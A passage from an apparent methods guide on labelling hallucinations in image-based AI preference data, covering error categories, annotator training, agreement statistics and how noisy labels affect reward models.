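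The rules for text and numbers are the clearest. "OPEN 5 DAYS" gets a number wrong, but the number comes from a sign, so the error is misread text. If the response quoted a second sign that was not in the image, the error would be an invention, because there was nothing to misread.

The claim about three apples shows why the order of the rules matters. Someone who starts at the top of the list could reason that the third apple is not in the picture and choose invention. The guideline's own example, "three people" when only two are visible, shows that miscounting is the intended answer. With a written order, annotators would not have to infer this. They could first check whether the error comes from reading text, then whether it concerns a quantity. If neither applies, they would check whether anything in the picture corresponds to the words, which separates inventions from mischaracterizations.

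That last boundary is the hardest to apply. Mickus and colleagues compared the annotators' choices with the types that a model judge or a human writer had assigned beforehand, and found frequent confusion between invention and mischaracterization. The examples in the guideline suggest one reason. "Red bus" is an invention if no bus is visible, while calling a van a bus is a mischaracterization. If the response mentions "a red bus" and the image shows a red van parked by the shop, both types fit, and the annotator has to decide whether the words refer to the van. The guideline could settle most such cases by telling annotators to choose mischaracterization whenever a similar object stands where the response puts it.

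Unsupported claims are even harder to sort by type. "The man is a doctor" could be a mischaracterization, since the man is in the picture and the list includes wrong identities. But the picture doesn't show that the identity is wrong, so an annotator could also call the job an invented property. Similarly, the claim about rain could be classified as an invented event or as a misdescription of the dark patch. Two annotators could agree that these claims are unsupported and still give them different types.

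This confusion often does no harm to a preference label, because if every error counts the same, annotators will reach the same choice whichever type they pick. It matters when the guideline ranks inventions as worse than wrong attributes, or when developers train on the types. Evidence from text-only data also suggests that annotators agree less when the distinctions are finer. In *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models*, Mishra, Asai and colleagues (2024) had annotators sort factual errors into six types. Annotators agreed 75.1% of the time on whether a sentence contained an error, but only 60.3% of the time on the exact type. The paper mentions Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, but reports percentages, so it is unclear whether these figures are corrected.

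Mishra and colleagues distinguish some of their error types by how the error would be fixed. A sentence contains an entity error if changing one name or date would make it true, and a relation error if the verb or preposition is wrong, as in a claim that the footballer Lionel Messi acquired the club PSG. A statement that no small change can fix goes into a different category. Image guidelines can use the same test. An annotator who would change "three" to "two" has found a miscount, and one who would delete the whole phrase about the dog has found an invention. The test is less helpful for the claim about the doctor, because it has several possible fixes.

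Error categories can help a team see where a model or an annotator goes wrong, and they help trainers choose practice items. If nobody plans to use a category for either purpose, the team can drop it, even if errors of that type occur. Annotators can then mark such cases "error" and add a short comment.

### What changed in the Multimodal RewardBench pilot

A pilot shows how annotators apply a draft guideline before their labels count. Yasunaga and colleagues ran several pilots for the part of their benchmark that covers instructions about images and long captions. For each item, three annotators judged whether each response was correct and which was better, and the team took the majority view. If only one response was correct, the two responses formed a correct and incorrect pair. If both were correct or both were incorrect, the overall comparison decided which was preferred. The team discarded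 an item if the three annotators gave three different comparisons or most saw no difference.

In the pilots, annotators flagged uncertain details, such as the liquid on the garage floor, as errors. Yasunaga and colleagues therefore told them to focus on major, objective errors.

They also told annotators to look for major omissions. If a user asks for a long caption and the response is only "this is a photo of a person", it contains no false statement, but annotators should treat it as inadequate. The same applies to a mathematical solution that skips a necessary step. Annotators would still have to decide whether response B's failure to mention the sign is a major omission.

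The final form sorts major problems into three kinds. Visual errors are critical misunderstandings or omissions of what the image shows. Knowledge errors are factual mistakes or serious misunderstandings of a specialist subject. The paper describes reasoning errors as flawed or inconsistent arguments, but the form defines them as "fully addressing the question with accurate reasoning and a consistent final answer", which describes good reasoning.

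The slip appears twice, once for each response. The heading "Major errors include" makes the intended meaning fairly clear, and the expert annotators may well have read it correctly. A literal reader could still report a major error in a response because its reasoning was sound. The risk is greater because "yes" on the form means that the response has a major error, while "yes" in the paper's summary of the task means that the response is correct. A good way to catch such mistakes is to give the final text to someone outside the team, along with one obviously right response and one obviously wrong one.

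After the revisions, the three annotators agreed unanimously on correctness in 75% of cases, up from 61%. For comparisons, what Yasunaga and colleagues call non-disagreement rose from 63% to 75%. They do not define the term, but it probably means that no two annotators preferred opposite responses, even if some chose "no difference". Three annotators picking at random among the first response, the second response and no difference would avoid opposite choices in 15 of the 27 combinations, or 56%. If that reading is right, the 63% under the first version of the instructions was only slightly better than chance.

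Yasunaga and colleagues credit the new instructions with the improvement. That is plausible, but the pilots were not a controlled comparison. The team made several changes at once, and annotators may also have improved with practice or seen easier items later. The paper also does not report the number of pilot items, so it is unclear whether the rise of 14 percentage points could be due to chance. With 50 items under each version, the margin of error on the difference would be about 18 points, which is larger than the rise. With 100 items, it would be about 13 points.

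Agreement can also rise because annotators stop reporting real errors. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fifth of the responses contain one minor error and nothing worse, and that each annotator has a 60% chance of noticing it. All three will notice it in 0.6³ = 21.6% of these responses, and all three will miss it in 0.4³ = 6.4%. They will therefore be unanimous on only 28% of them. If the guideline then tells annotators to ignore minor errors, they will all call these responses correct. Assume that they are unanimous on 69% of the remaining responses both before and after the change:

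unanimous before = 0.2 × 0.28 + 0.8 × 0.69 = 0.61

unanimous after = 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.69 = 0.75

These are the two figures from the pilot, but in this example the annotators haven't become any better at examining pictures. A fifth of the responses now count as correct although each contains an error. The real improvement may not have happened this way, and the instruction to report omissions gave annotators something new to disagree about. But we can't tell from the agreement rates alone whether the instructions improved or led annotators to overlook errors.

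To tell the two apart, a team can randomly assign annotators to the old or new guideline and give everyone the same items, including some with known large and small errors. The team can then compare how often annotators within each group agree and how many of the known errors each group finds. The revision has worked if agreement is higher under the new guideline and the annotators using it still find the errors that matter.

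The word "major" also needs examples. In one of the benchmark's published items, two long captions describe the same bunch of carrots, but one calls the palest carrots "pale, creamy yellow" and the other "creamy white". The annotators' majority verdict on correctness was the same for both captions, and they chose between them on overall preference. If the user had asked about the carrots' colour, the difference could have decided which caption was better. A pilot should therefore include the same error under two different prompts, to teach annotators to judge severity by what the user wanted to know.

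### Practice, training sessions and tests

Annotators for SHEEP first worked alone through ten practice items that did not enter the dataset. They then attended a briefing and could use the shared list of questions for the rest of the month. Each annotator labelled about 1,250 items that month. The people who wrote SHEEP's deliberately flawed answers had taken part in the pilots and worked through the same ten items.

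Excluding practice items from the data keeps beginners' mistakes out of it. But with five types of error and one case on each side of every boundary, all ten items are used up, leaving no room for a hedge, a doubtful inference or a question with a false premise. The briefing and the question list can cover some of these, but annotators learn more from attempting a case and comparing their answer with an explanation than from hearing the rule.

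Two text projects trained annotators in 45-minute sessions. For HalluVerse25, Abdaljalil and colleagues explained the guideline to two native speakers of each language and gave them a written protocol with examples of each type of error. Mishra and colleagues trained 20 students in person and online, half of them undergraduates and half graduate students in language processing. Before the training, nine experts piloted the list of error types to check that it covered the range of mistakes.

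Neither project shows that 45 minutes of training is enough for annotating pictures. HalluVerse25's annotators saw the original sentence next to the altered one, so they could find the error by looking for the difference. Annotators of image-grounded preference data have no correct version to compare with. In HalluVerse25, agreement measured by Cohen's kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.75 for English, 0.72 for Arabic and 0.81 for Turkish. In Halluverse-M3, which also used a training session and a protocol with examples, it ranged from 0.74 for Hindi to 0.83 for English. All these annotators had been trained, so the figures don't measure how much the training helped. A team would need to give the same items to trained and untrained annotators to measure that.

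Yang and colleagues relied more on selecting annotators. Candidates to annotate PHD needed a university degree, an English test certificate and skill in finding reliable information online. They read a guide to the task and then took a qualification test, which the researchers marked by hand. Three of the ten people who took it passed.

The length of such a test affects who passes. Suppose the pass mark is 80%. In a test of ten questions, someone who is right 85% of the time has an 82% chance of passing, and someone who is right 70% of the time still has a 38% chance. With 50 questions, those chances become 88% and 8%. A short test can exclude people who have misunderstood the task, but it does not reliably separate good annotators from mediocre ones.

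The choice of test questions matters as much as their number. A test made up largely of cases like the doctor's coat will select people who happen to share the researchers' view of how much evidence is enough. That may be acceptable in prescriptive annotation if the guideline states the rule and the test checks whether candidates can apply it. Without a stated rule, candidates who fail may be as careful as those who pass, and the remaining annotators will agree partly because the team removed everyone who disagreed.

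Yang and colleagues also checked annotators at each stage by planting articles that researchers had already labelled. Average agreement with the researchers was 0.85 on Cohen's kappa. This is a stronger check than agreement between annotators, who can all make the same mistake. But it still depends on the researchers being right, and the 0.85 came from three annotators who had already passed a strict test.

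For preference data, a team can make planted pairs from a response it has checked carefully. It might change "two apples" to "three apples" in a correct description and see whether annotators prefer the original. The set should also include pairs with no errors in either response. An annotator who marks every doubtful phrase will catch all the planted mistakes, and the team can only see from the error-free pairs that this person also rejects true statements. The planted items should look like the rest, because annotators who recognise them may check them more carefully than the others.

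### Skills that pictures require

Annotators who know the guidelines perfectly can still give the wrong label when a detail is hard to see or the subject is hard to understand. Training them on the rules does little to prevent these errors.

Zhang and colleagues describe a question about a high-resolution image that did not contain the information the user wanted. Several models answered anyway, and the human annotators rejected these answers and wrote the correct one. To confirm that something is absent, an annotator has to search the whole image at a size where small details are legible. The annotation page should therefore let people zoom in, and practice items should include some claims that look true in a reduced copy but are false at full size.

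Counting is much harder in a crowded image, such as a photo of a market stall, because annotators can miss overlapping items or lose their place and count an item twice. Trainers can have them count from one side of the image to the other, then recount without looking at the first result. Some questions also require reading a sign. In one item from Multimodal RewardBench, the user asks how many directions a car at a traffic light can take. The preferred response gives three, based on a sign with three arrows, and the rejected one gives two. An annotator who looked only at the road could easily choose the wrong response.

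Practice items with charts can train annotators to read the axes and units before they look at the response, and to do the calculation themselves. If the vertical axis starts at 50, a bar for 70 looks twice as tall as a bar for 60, although the value is only 17% higher. An annotator who judges by the height of the bars will accept the false claim that "sales doubled".

Diagrams in geometry problems can also mislead when the question has no solution. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the user wants the length of one side of a figure, but the question does not contain enough information to work it out. Two models attempted an answer, but the human annotators recognised that the problem could not be solved as stated and explained this in their ranking. Someone who assumed that every question must have an answer might have rewarded the most convincing calculation.

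Specialist knowledge is the hardest of these skills to teach in a short session. One of Multimodal RewardBench's chemistry questions shows three molecules and asks for their order of acidity. The two responses differ even on what the drawing shows, with the third molecule having one ester group and two ketone groups according to the preferred response, but two ester groups according to the rejected one. An annotator needs to be able to read the drawing to settle that, and to know how the groups affect acidity to judge the rest of the argument. No guideline of reasonable length could supply this knowledge, so Yasunaga and colleagues recruited people who already had it.

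Judging long responses takes patience more than knowledge. Zhang and colleagues report that even skilled annotators struggle to see the differences between long answers that are mostly right, because the errors may be confined to a few words. Practice on short descriptions does not prepare annotators for this, so some training items should be as long as the real ones and contain a single small error near the end, where attention is likely to be weakest.

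### Reviewing labels while the work continues

Zhang and colleagues had more than 50 annotators work on MM-RLHF for two months, supported by eight researchers who specialised in models that handle images and text. These experts periodically checked samples and discussed problems with the annotators, who then redid low-quality work. The annotation page showed the detailed scoring criteria next to the responses and had a section where reviewers could verify the scores.

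Displaying the criteria on the page is sensible because people forget some of the rules after several weeks. Review has a similar purpose, but its value depends on what counts as low quality. A reviewer who returns a label because the annotator missed the third apple is correcting a mistake, while one who returns it because they would have accepted "doctor" is imposing an opinion, unless the guideline covers the case. Annotators will soon learn what their reviewer likes, so a team with eight reviewers could end up with eight slightly different sets of habits. Reviewers can guard against this by labelling some of the same items independently and comparing their answers before they correct anyone else's.

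For both HalluVerse25 and Halluverse-M3, the two annotators for each language discussed each disagreement until they agreed on a label. This works well when one of them has overlooked something, but when the guideline is unclear, the more confident person may win the argument, and another pair may settle the same question differently. The team should keep both original labels and record the reason for the final one. If that reason is not based on a rule in the guideline, the guideline probably needs a new rule, with the disputed item as its example.

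## Measuring agreement and finding out why annotators differ

The simplest measure of agreement between two annotators is raw agreement, the share of items they label the same way when working independently. If two people check 100 responses for errors and reach the same verdict on 84, their raw agreement is 84%.

Some of those matches would happen by luck, since two people who tossed a coin for every response would agree about half the time. Most projects therefore report a coefficient that corrects for chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Coefficients differ in how they estimate chance agreement, and the choice of coefficient can affect the result more than the annotators' labels do.

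### Correcting for chance

Cohen's kappa, for two annotators, is:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement depends on how often each annotator uses each label. If each marks an error in half of the 100 responses, then by chance both would mark 25% and neither would mark another 25%. The expected agreement is therefore 0.5, and kappa is 0.34/0.5 = 0.68. If each marks an error in only a tenth of the responses, then by chance both would mark 1% and neither would mark 81%. The expected agreement rises to 0.82, and kappa falls to 0.02/0.18 = 0.11.

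Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

Krippendorff's alpha calculates expected disagreement from all annotators' pooled labels. It works with any number of annotators, allows for skipped items, and can count ratings of 4 and 5 as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 1 and 5. The free-marginal coefficient sets expected agreement at one divided by the number of labels, regardless of how often annotators use each label, so expected agreement is always 0.5 for a choice between "error" and "no error".

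| | Each marks half the responses | Each marks a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Both mark an error | 42 | 2 |
| Only one does | 16 | 16 |
| Neither does | 42 | 82 |
| Raw agreement | 84% | 84% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.68 | 0.11 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.68 | 0.12 |
| Free-marginal coefficient | 0.68 | 0.68 |

The low kappa reflects a real problem. In the second case, when one annotator marks an error in a response, the other marks one in the same response only 20% of the time, compared with 84% in the first case. This should worry a team that uses its labels to find errors, and the free-marginal value would not show it.

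But kappa also depends on how many responses are faulty, even when the annotators' accuracy stays the same. Suppose two annotators each catch 90% of faulty responses and wrongly mark 5% of sound ones, independently of each other. If half the responses are faulty, kappa is 0.72. If one in twenty is faulty, kappa falls to 0.41, while the free-marginal value rises from 0.73 to 0.80. Neither coefficient allows a fair comparison between batches with different error rates, so a team should also report the raw agreement and how often annotators used each label.

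The same arithmetic can make a scoring program look worse than it is. In *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (Roy, Bhatia and Eger, 2026), human judges and a program called ProtoScore chose which of two generated images fit a prompt. For pictures of objects, the majority of human judges picked the correct image 82% of the time, and ProtoScore picked it 98% of the time. Kappa between the two was only 0.178, which Roy and colleagues treat as limited agreement with people. If each choice had two options, judges with those rates must differ on at least 16% of pairs, which limits their kappa to about 0.17. Allowing for rounding, ProtoScore reached that limit. For pictures of animals, the limit is about 0.7 but kappa was still only 0.182, so there the program and the people did tend to get different pairs wrong.

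### Agreement on marked text

The usual measure of agreement on highlighted text is intersection over union, the number of characters that both annotators marked divided by the number that at least one marked. In the earlier example, the three annotators marked "three", "three apples" and "The basket holds three apples". The first and second marks score 5/12 = 0.42, the first and third score 5/29 = 0.17, and the second and third score 12/29 = 0.41. The average is 0.33, although all three annotators found the same error.

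High overlap does not show that annotators marked carefully either. In the French record about the black sheep, the annotator who highlighted the whole answer has an overlap of 0.66 with the one who marked two long passages, while the two more selective annotators have an overlap of only 0.58 with each other.

The team needs a separate rule for responses that neither annotator marked, because their overlap is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Suppose two annotators leave the same 80 of 100 responses unmarked and have an average overlap of 0.4 on the other 20. The overall average is 0.88 if the team counts the unmarked responses as perfect overlap and 0.4 if it leaves them out.

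### What SHEEP measured

SHEEP is large enough to show how much agreement depends on the material. For this dataset, Mickus and colleagues collected 20,000 answers to questions about images, 5,000 each in Chinese, English, French and Italian. Five vision-language models produced 18,400 of the answers, and people supplied the other 1,600. Each answer was judged by three annotators from a group of about twelve for its language. The images and questions came from two collections that include difficult material, such as questions with false premises and photographs of three-legged cats, so annotators might agree more on ordinary pictures.

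For each language, the team selected 2,300 model outputs at random and used a model judge to help select another 2,300, so as to include more counting and reading errors. The remaining 400 contained deliberate mistakes. Writers produced 100 of these in the language itself, and the other 300 were machine translations that people had checked and corrected.

Mickus and colleagues used a free-marginal version of alpha to measure how far annotators agreed on whether an answer contained any error. With two labels, this alpha equals 1 minus twice the share of paired verdicts that differ, so the last two columns below can be calculated from the first.

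| Source of the answers | Free-marginal alpha | Raw agreement between two annotators | All three agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random model outputs | 0.41 | about 70% | about 56% |
| Outputs preselected by a model | 0.46 | about 73% | about 60% |
| Errors written by people | 0.57 | about 79% | about 68% |

For random outputs, then, the three annotators disagreed on about 44% of answers, not counting disagreements about which words were wrong or what type of error it was.

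Mickus and colleagues attribute the differences to how the answers were chosen, because the same annotators judged all three groups. This is plausible, since writers had to include one type of mistake and make sure annotators could find it from the image, while a model's answer may contain several borderline inferences. But the coefficient could also account for part of the rise. Every human-written answer contains a planted mistake, and people who marked 85% of answers without reading them would score 0.49 on this measure.

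Agreement on the type of error helps to show whether human-written errors were really easier to agree on, because the team measured it with ordinary alpha, which does correct for how often people use each label. Among answers that all three annotators had marked, alpha was 0.43 for random outputs, 0.50 for preselected ones and 0.63 for human-written ones, so the human-written errors were easier to agree on. (One appendix table seems to have two column headings swapped, so these values follow the order in the other tables.) A team that measures agreement on planted mistakes should therefore expect a lower figure on real responses.

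The model that wrote the answer made at least as much difference. With the same annotators and guideline, agreement on whether an error was present ranged from 0.50 for Gemma 3, the largest of the five, to 0.30 for Qwen3-VL, or from 75% to 65% in raw agreement. If agreement drops after a project switches models midway, the team should compare the two models' responses before retraining the annotators.

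The values were 0.50 for Chinese, 0.47 for English, 0.46 for Italian and 0.32 for French. Each language had its own annotators, and the questions outside English were machine translations. The French result could come from the wording of the questions or from the eleven people who finished the work.

Span overlap on the preselected outputs was 0.42, or 0.31 when the error types also had to match. The French annotators agreed least about whether an answer contained an error, but their span overlap was higher than the English annotators', at 0.39 against 0.35. The French group might therefore need a clearer definition of an error, and the English group a clearer rule about how much text to mark.

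### Why another benchmark reached 0.958

People can agree almost perfectly about pictures under other conditions. In *Visual Hallucinations of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2024), four annotators labelled 100 yes/no questions from VHTest, a benchmark of generated images. Their Fleiss' kappa, a chance-corrected measure of agreement among more than two annotators, was 0.958. If the answers were evenly split between yes and no, they would score about the same if one annotator disagreed with the other three on four questions and all four agreed on the rest.

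The benchmark's design explains much of this. A person wrote each question after looking at the image, and discarded the image if no question about it had an unambiguous answer. Huang and colleagues also balanced the yes and no answers, which prevents the drop in kappa explained earlier. An annotator deciding whether a pear is square knows where to look and what to check, while SHEEP's annotators had to search a whole answer for anything that might be wrong.

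The question templates also specify details that guidelines often leave open. Questions about direction state the viewer's perspective and list the possible answers, and one template asks whether an object is "on and touching" another. A preference project can use this approach by having annotators check one claim at a time, but it cannot expect the same agreement, because a VHTest worker would have discarded a question as doubtful as whether the man in the white coat is a doctor.

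The pilot figures from Multimodal RewardBench, where unanimity on correctness rose from 61% to 75%, fall between these two projects' figures once converted to the same measure. When three annotators split over two labels, one of the three pairs still agrees, so raw pairwise agreement is the unanimous share plus a third of the rest. This gives 74% and 83%, or free-marginal values of about 0.48 and 0.67.

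The later value is higher than any of SHEEP's, but the tasks differ. Yasunaga and colleagues asked about major errors only, and their form also allowed "I don't know", which the conversion ignores. *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) also describes the benchmark's general correctness category as covering adherence to instructions as well as factual accuracy. A team can use such numbers as a rough guide to what is achievable, but comparing its results with its own earlier ones on the same kind of item is more informative.

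### Sorting disagreements by cause

An agreement coefficient does not show why annotators disagree. Mickus and colleagues point to earlier studies in which annotators had different ideas of what counts as a hallucination and where a marked passage begins and ends, and different knowledge of the subject. With images, one annotator may also have overlooked something, or the image may be too unclear to settle the claim. Each cause needs a different remedy, so it helps to sort a random sample of disagreements by cause before rewriting the guideline. If a cause accounts for 30% of a sample of 100, the margin of error is about nine percentage points.

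When annotators disagree on a preference label, the person sorting the disagreements should first compare their verdicts on individual claims. If those all match, the annotators disagree about weighting, and looking at the picture again will not help.

For marked text, a program can find cases where the highlighted passages overlap. Most of these will be disagreements about boundaries, which a reader can quickly confirm. For the remaining cases, the team asks the annotators who judged each disputed claim to check it against the picture again, without telling them what anyone else decided. Someone who had missed the miscount will now see two apples and change the verdict. The team should mix in some claims it has already verified, because an annotator who reverses those too is probably just reacting to being asked twice.

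If both annotators keep their verdicts, each writes down what the relevant part of the picture shows and why that settles the claim. If both write "a man in a white coat" but only one considers this enough to call him a doctor, they need a clearer rule. If one adds that the logo on the coat belongs to a chain of pharmacies, they differ in what they know. If one describes a dark patch on the pavement as water and the other as a shadow, a third person can examine the image at full size. If that person can't tell either, the annotators disagree because the image is unclear.

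| Cause | What the second look reveals | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Missed error | One annotator changes the verdict | Larger images, shorter sessions, or a second person to search each response |
| Unclear rule | The descriptions match but the verdicts differ | A new rule with an example on each side, then relabelling of the affected items |
| Unclear image | The descriptions differ even at full size | A better copy of the image, or a "cannot tell" label |
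| Unequal knowledge | One verdict rests on a fact the other annotator lacks | Give both the fact, or send the item to a specialist |
| Span boundaries | Both marks cover the same error | Measure agreement by claim, and have annotators mark the shortest text that must change |

Some disagreements will have two causes. Annotators might disagree about the claim that the street is possibly in Paris because they interpret the rule on hedges differently and because only some of them recognise the architecture. Two people should sort the sample separately, since they may also disagree. The guideline is often vaguest on the cases they can't place.

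The sample should also include some responses on which all annotators agreed. If all three annotators overlooked the miscount in response A, their ratings would count as full agreement, and someone reviewing only disagreements would not see the error.

### Whether disagreement is noise or information

The procedure treats most disagreements as problems to solve. That suits prescriptive annotation, but some researchers object that it discards useful information. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, studied judgements about whether one sentence follows from another. People kept disagreeing even when the researchers collected more ratings and varied the amount of context, which suggests that the disagreements were not only mistakes. Plank argued in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (2022) that projects that try to minimise variation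 wrongly assume every item has one true label.

In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) analysed text-only data in which several people had rated the same response from 0 to 4. For correctness, the ratings differed by at least two points in 42% of cases and formed separate clusters in 28%. If people were merely imprecise, their ratings should gather around one value, so Wang and colleagues conclude that a single score hides a real division among raters. They built a reward model that predicts a distribution of ratings.

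Ratings can form clusters even when only one group has a defensible view. If half the annotators notice a serious error and half miss it, the ratings will split into high and low just as they would over a matter of taste. Wang and colleagues say that the pattern is stronger for subjective qualities, but the figures for helpfulness, 43% and 28%, are almost the same as those for correctness. Unless correctness is as subjective as helpfulness, some of the clusters probably come from missed errors or different readings of the scale.

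The new reward model also had mixed results on this point. For helpfulness, its predicted distributions were closer to the human ratings than those of any simple alternative on all three measures of distance. For correctness, it did better than a single predicted score, but slightly worse on two of the three measures than giving every response the same fixed distribution. It predicted split ratings more often for responses that people had disagreed about, so it had learned something about where disagreement occurs.

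Wang and colleagues also dropped the 30% of decisions that the reward model was least certain about. Accuracy on the rest rose by an average of 2.8 percentage points across five sets of tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems. Here, a wide spread of predicted ratings indicated a likely mistake rather than a difference in values.

For factual accuracy, what a disagreement means depends largely on its cause. An annotator who fails to see that there are two apples is simply mistaken about the count, although the mistake may be a sign that the basket is hard to see. When annotators have all examined the dark patch and still disagree about whether it is water or shadow, their disagreement reflects ambiguous evidence, and a response that hedges would be more honest than one that does not. Disagreement caused by unclear rules, as with the doctor, falls between these cases. It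 shows that ordinary readers draw the line in different places, which a team may want to know before it sets a rule.

### Turning several labels into one

Most training methods need one label for each item, so the team has to combine its annotators' answers, usually by majority vote. This works well when each annotator is more likely to be right than wrong, because the others will usually outvote an occasional mistake. But for errors so hard to spot that each annotator will probably miss them, a majority vote finds fewer than one person working alone. If three annotators each independently have a 40% chance of noticing an error, at least two will notice it only 35% of the time, while at least one will notice it 78% of the time. A team that mainly wants to catch errors should therefore check everything that any annotator marked as an error, even if the others didn't mark it.

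Adjudication provides that check. Someone who did not label the item reads the competing verdicts, looks at the picture again and decides. This works well when annotators disagree because of missed errors or gaps in knowledge, provided the adjudicator has the missing knowledge. It works less well when a rule is unclear, because the adjudicator's own reading of the rule then goes into the data without appearing in the guideline. It is also slow, since at SHEEP's rate of disagreement on random outputs, an adjudicator would have to review more than four answers in ten.

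A soft label records how the annotators split. If two annotators prefer response B and one prefers A, B gets a probability of two thirds, and a reward model can train towards that figure instead of 1. This is reasonable when the image is unclear, but it treats every disagreement as doubt. In the published record about the black sheep, all three annotators marked the words "mouton noir" (black sheep), which therefore have a value of 1. The words "est en train de" (is in the process of) have a value of two thirds because one annotator left them out of a marked passage, so the value doesn't measure how sure anyone was.

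Soft labels from three people are also very coarse. Even if annotators in general were evenly divided over a pair, all three would agree a quarter of the time, and the label would then show no disagreement.

The remaining option is to discard instances on which annotators can't agree, as Jin and colleagues did for Omni-Reward. They had already removed 23% of instances because the criteria were too vague or too specific. Those instances were not necessarily hard, and some could perhaps have been kept if given a better criterion. They then removed 15% for conflicting preferences. This must also be a share of the original set, because they report a total of 38% for both steps. About one in five of the instances that remained after the first step were therefore removed in the second.

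The second step removes hard cases along with careless labels. Suppose a team has 800 easy pairs, which each annotator labels correctly 97% of the time, and 200 hard pairs, which each annotator labels correctly 70% of the time. Three annotators label every pair, and their mistakes are independent.

| Method | Easy pairs kept | Hard pairs kept | Hard pairs kept with the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
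| Majority vote | 800 | 200 | 43 |
| Keep only unanimous pairs | 730 | 74 | 5 |

Discarding gives much cleaner labels, but the share of hard pairs drops from 20% to 9%. In image data, hard pairs would include those involving small objects, blurred signs and borderline inferences from the picture. A benchmark built this way has few of the cases where a reward model most needs testing, so a high score may be weak evidence of how well the model handles them.

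Discarding items that annotators disagree on also raises any agreement measured afterwards. Jin and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.701 but don't say whether they calculated it before or after the discards. Their annotators were three doctoral students who co-wrote the paper and wrote the criteria themselves. Outside annotators using the same criteria might agree less. The figure also covers nine tasks, and only 528 of the 3,725 remaining pairs ask for a text response to an image.

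No single method suits all five causes, so a team that has sorted its disagreements by cause can combine several. It can adjudicate missed errors, relabel items after a rule change, send specialist questions to specialists and keep soft labels for pictures that nobody can settle. It can do this only if it has kept the original labels. SHEEP's records contain each annotator's marks and comments as well as the combined values, so anyone can combine the marks in a different way.

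## What inconsistent labels do to the trained model

Some of the labels a team trains on will be wrong, however it combines its annotators' answers. The harm depends partly on how many are wrong and partly on whether the mistakes follow a pattern. Slips of attention that favour no particular kind of response largely cancel out over many pairs. But if annotators tend to overlook errors in one kind of response, those mistakes all push the model towards producing it.

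### Random mistakes

Suppose 90% of careful annotators would prefer response B to response A, but a random 20% of the labels come out reversed. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, give the share of labels that will favour B:

observed share = (1 − ε) × p + ε × (1 − p)

Here p is the share of careful annotators who prefer B, and ε is the flip rate, the chance that a label is reversed. The observed share is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

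Under the Bradley-Terry model, if a share s of the labels favor B, the best-fitting score gap is log(s / (1 − s)). The flips therefore reduce the gap from log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 to log(0.74/0.26) = 1.05. B still scores higher, as it would at any flip rate below one half.

| Careful annotators who prefer B | Labels that favour B after 20% flips | Score gap without flips | Score gap with flips |
|---|---|---|---|
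| 60% | 56% | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 90% | 74% | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| 99% | 79% | 4.60 | 1.35 |

Flips shrink the largest gaps most. At a flip rate of 20%, no gap can exceed log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, so the reward model separates an obvious error from a debatable one less than it should. Training also has less effect. In theory, training multiplies the model's original odds of writing B instead of A by e^(gap/β), where β controls how far the model may move. When β is 1, that factor is 9.0 without flips and 2.8 with them.

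More labels can make up for random flips. If three careful annotators judge the pair independently, a majority will choose B 97% of the time. With the flips, that falls to 83%, and the team would need 13 annotators to get back to 97%.

Developers can also correct the loss if they know the flip rate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula for DPO:

corrected loss = [ (1 − ε) × loss for the label as given − ε × loss for the opposite label ] / (1 − 2ε)

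When ε is 0.2, each pair contributes 1.33 times its ordinary loss minus 0.33 times the loss for the opposite label. Averaged over correct and reversed labels, the extra terms cancel, leaving the loss that clean labels would give. When ε is 0.5, the labels carry no information and the denominator is zero.

According to the guide, flip rates of 5% to 20% cover most real annotation. A team can roughly estimate its own flip rate, ε, from how often two annotators agree. If every pair has one right label and annotators err independently, the agreement rate is (1 − ε)² + ε², or 68% at a flip rate of 20%. Wang and colleagues cite agreement of about 63% on Anthropic-HH, a text-only preference dataset, which would imply a flip rate of about 25%. But agreement doesn't show whether the mistakes are random, and a mistake that both annotators make counts as agreement.

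The calculation also assumes that the reward model learns the average of many labels. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) warns that reward models tend to memorise erroneous patterns instead. Experiments with text-only models suggest that even random flips harm the trained model. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), a model trained by DPO on labels with 10% flipped had a win rate of 45.9% against one trained on clean labels, where 50% would mean that the two were equally good. With 30% flipped, the win rate was 34.5%. In a similar test on safety preferences in *CompassDPO* (2026), with up to 30% flips, every method got worse as the flips increased, including DPO with corrections that assume one flip rate for the whole dataset.

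Some methods try to find the reversed labels and give them less weight. The method in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* won about 54% of its comparisons with the model trained on clean labels, but at most half of the labels it flagged were real flips. In *Entropy-Guided Data-Efficient Training for Multimodal Reasoning Reward Models*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) filter image data by entropy, a measure of how uncertain a model's output is, which they use as a sign of both annotation noise and difficulty. Such a filter may therefore remove a correct label on a blurred sign along with a careless label on a clear picture.

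### Mistakes that follow a pattern

Suppose a fifth of the pairs in a dataset compare a short, accurate response with a long, confident one that contains an easily missed error. Careful annotators would choose the short response 90% of the time, but the project's annotators often miss the error and choose the short response only 40% of the time. The short response's score minus the long one's is then log(0.4/0.6) = −0.41, so the reward model ranks the inaccurate response higher.

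By the earlier formula, these pairs have a flip rate of 62.5%. If the other four fifths of the dataset have a flip rate of 5%, the overall rate is 16.5%. This is lower than the rate in the random example, but here the order reverses for a whole class of responses.

Collecting ten times as many labels would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong gap. Adding annotators to each pair would increase the error, because a majority vote reinforces a mistake that most of them make. The corrected loss also fails. With ε set to the overall rate of 16.5%, it adjusts the share for the short response from 0.4 to (0.4 − 0.165) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.35, which is even further from 0.9.

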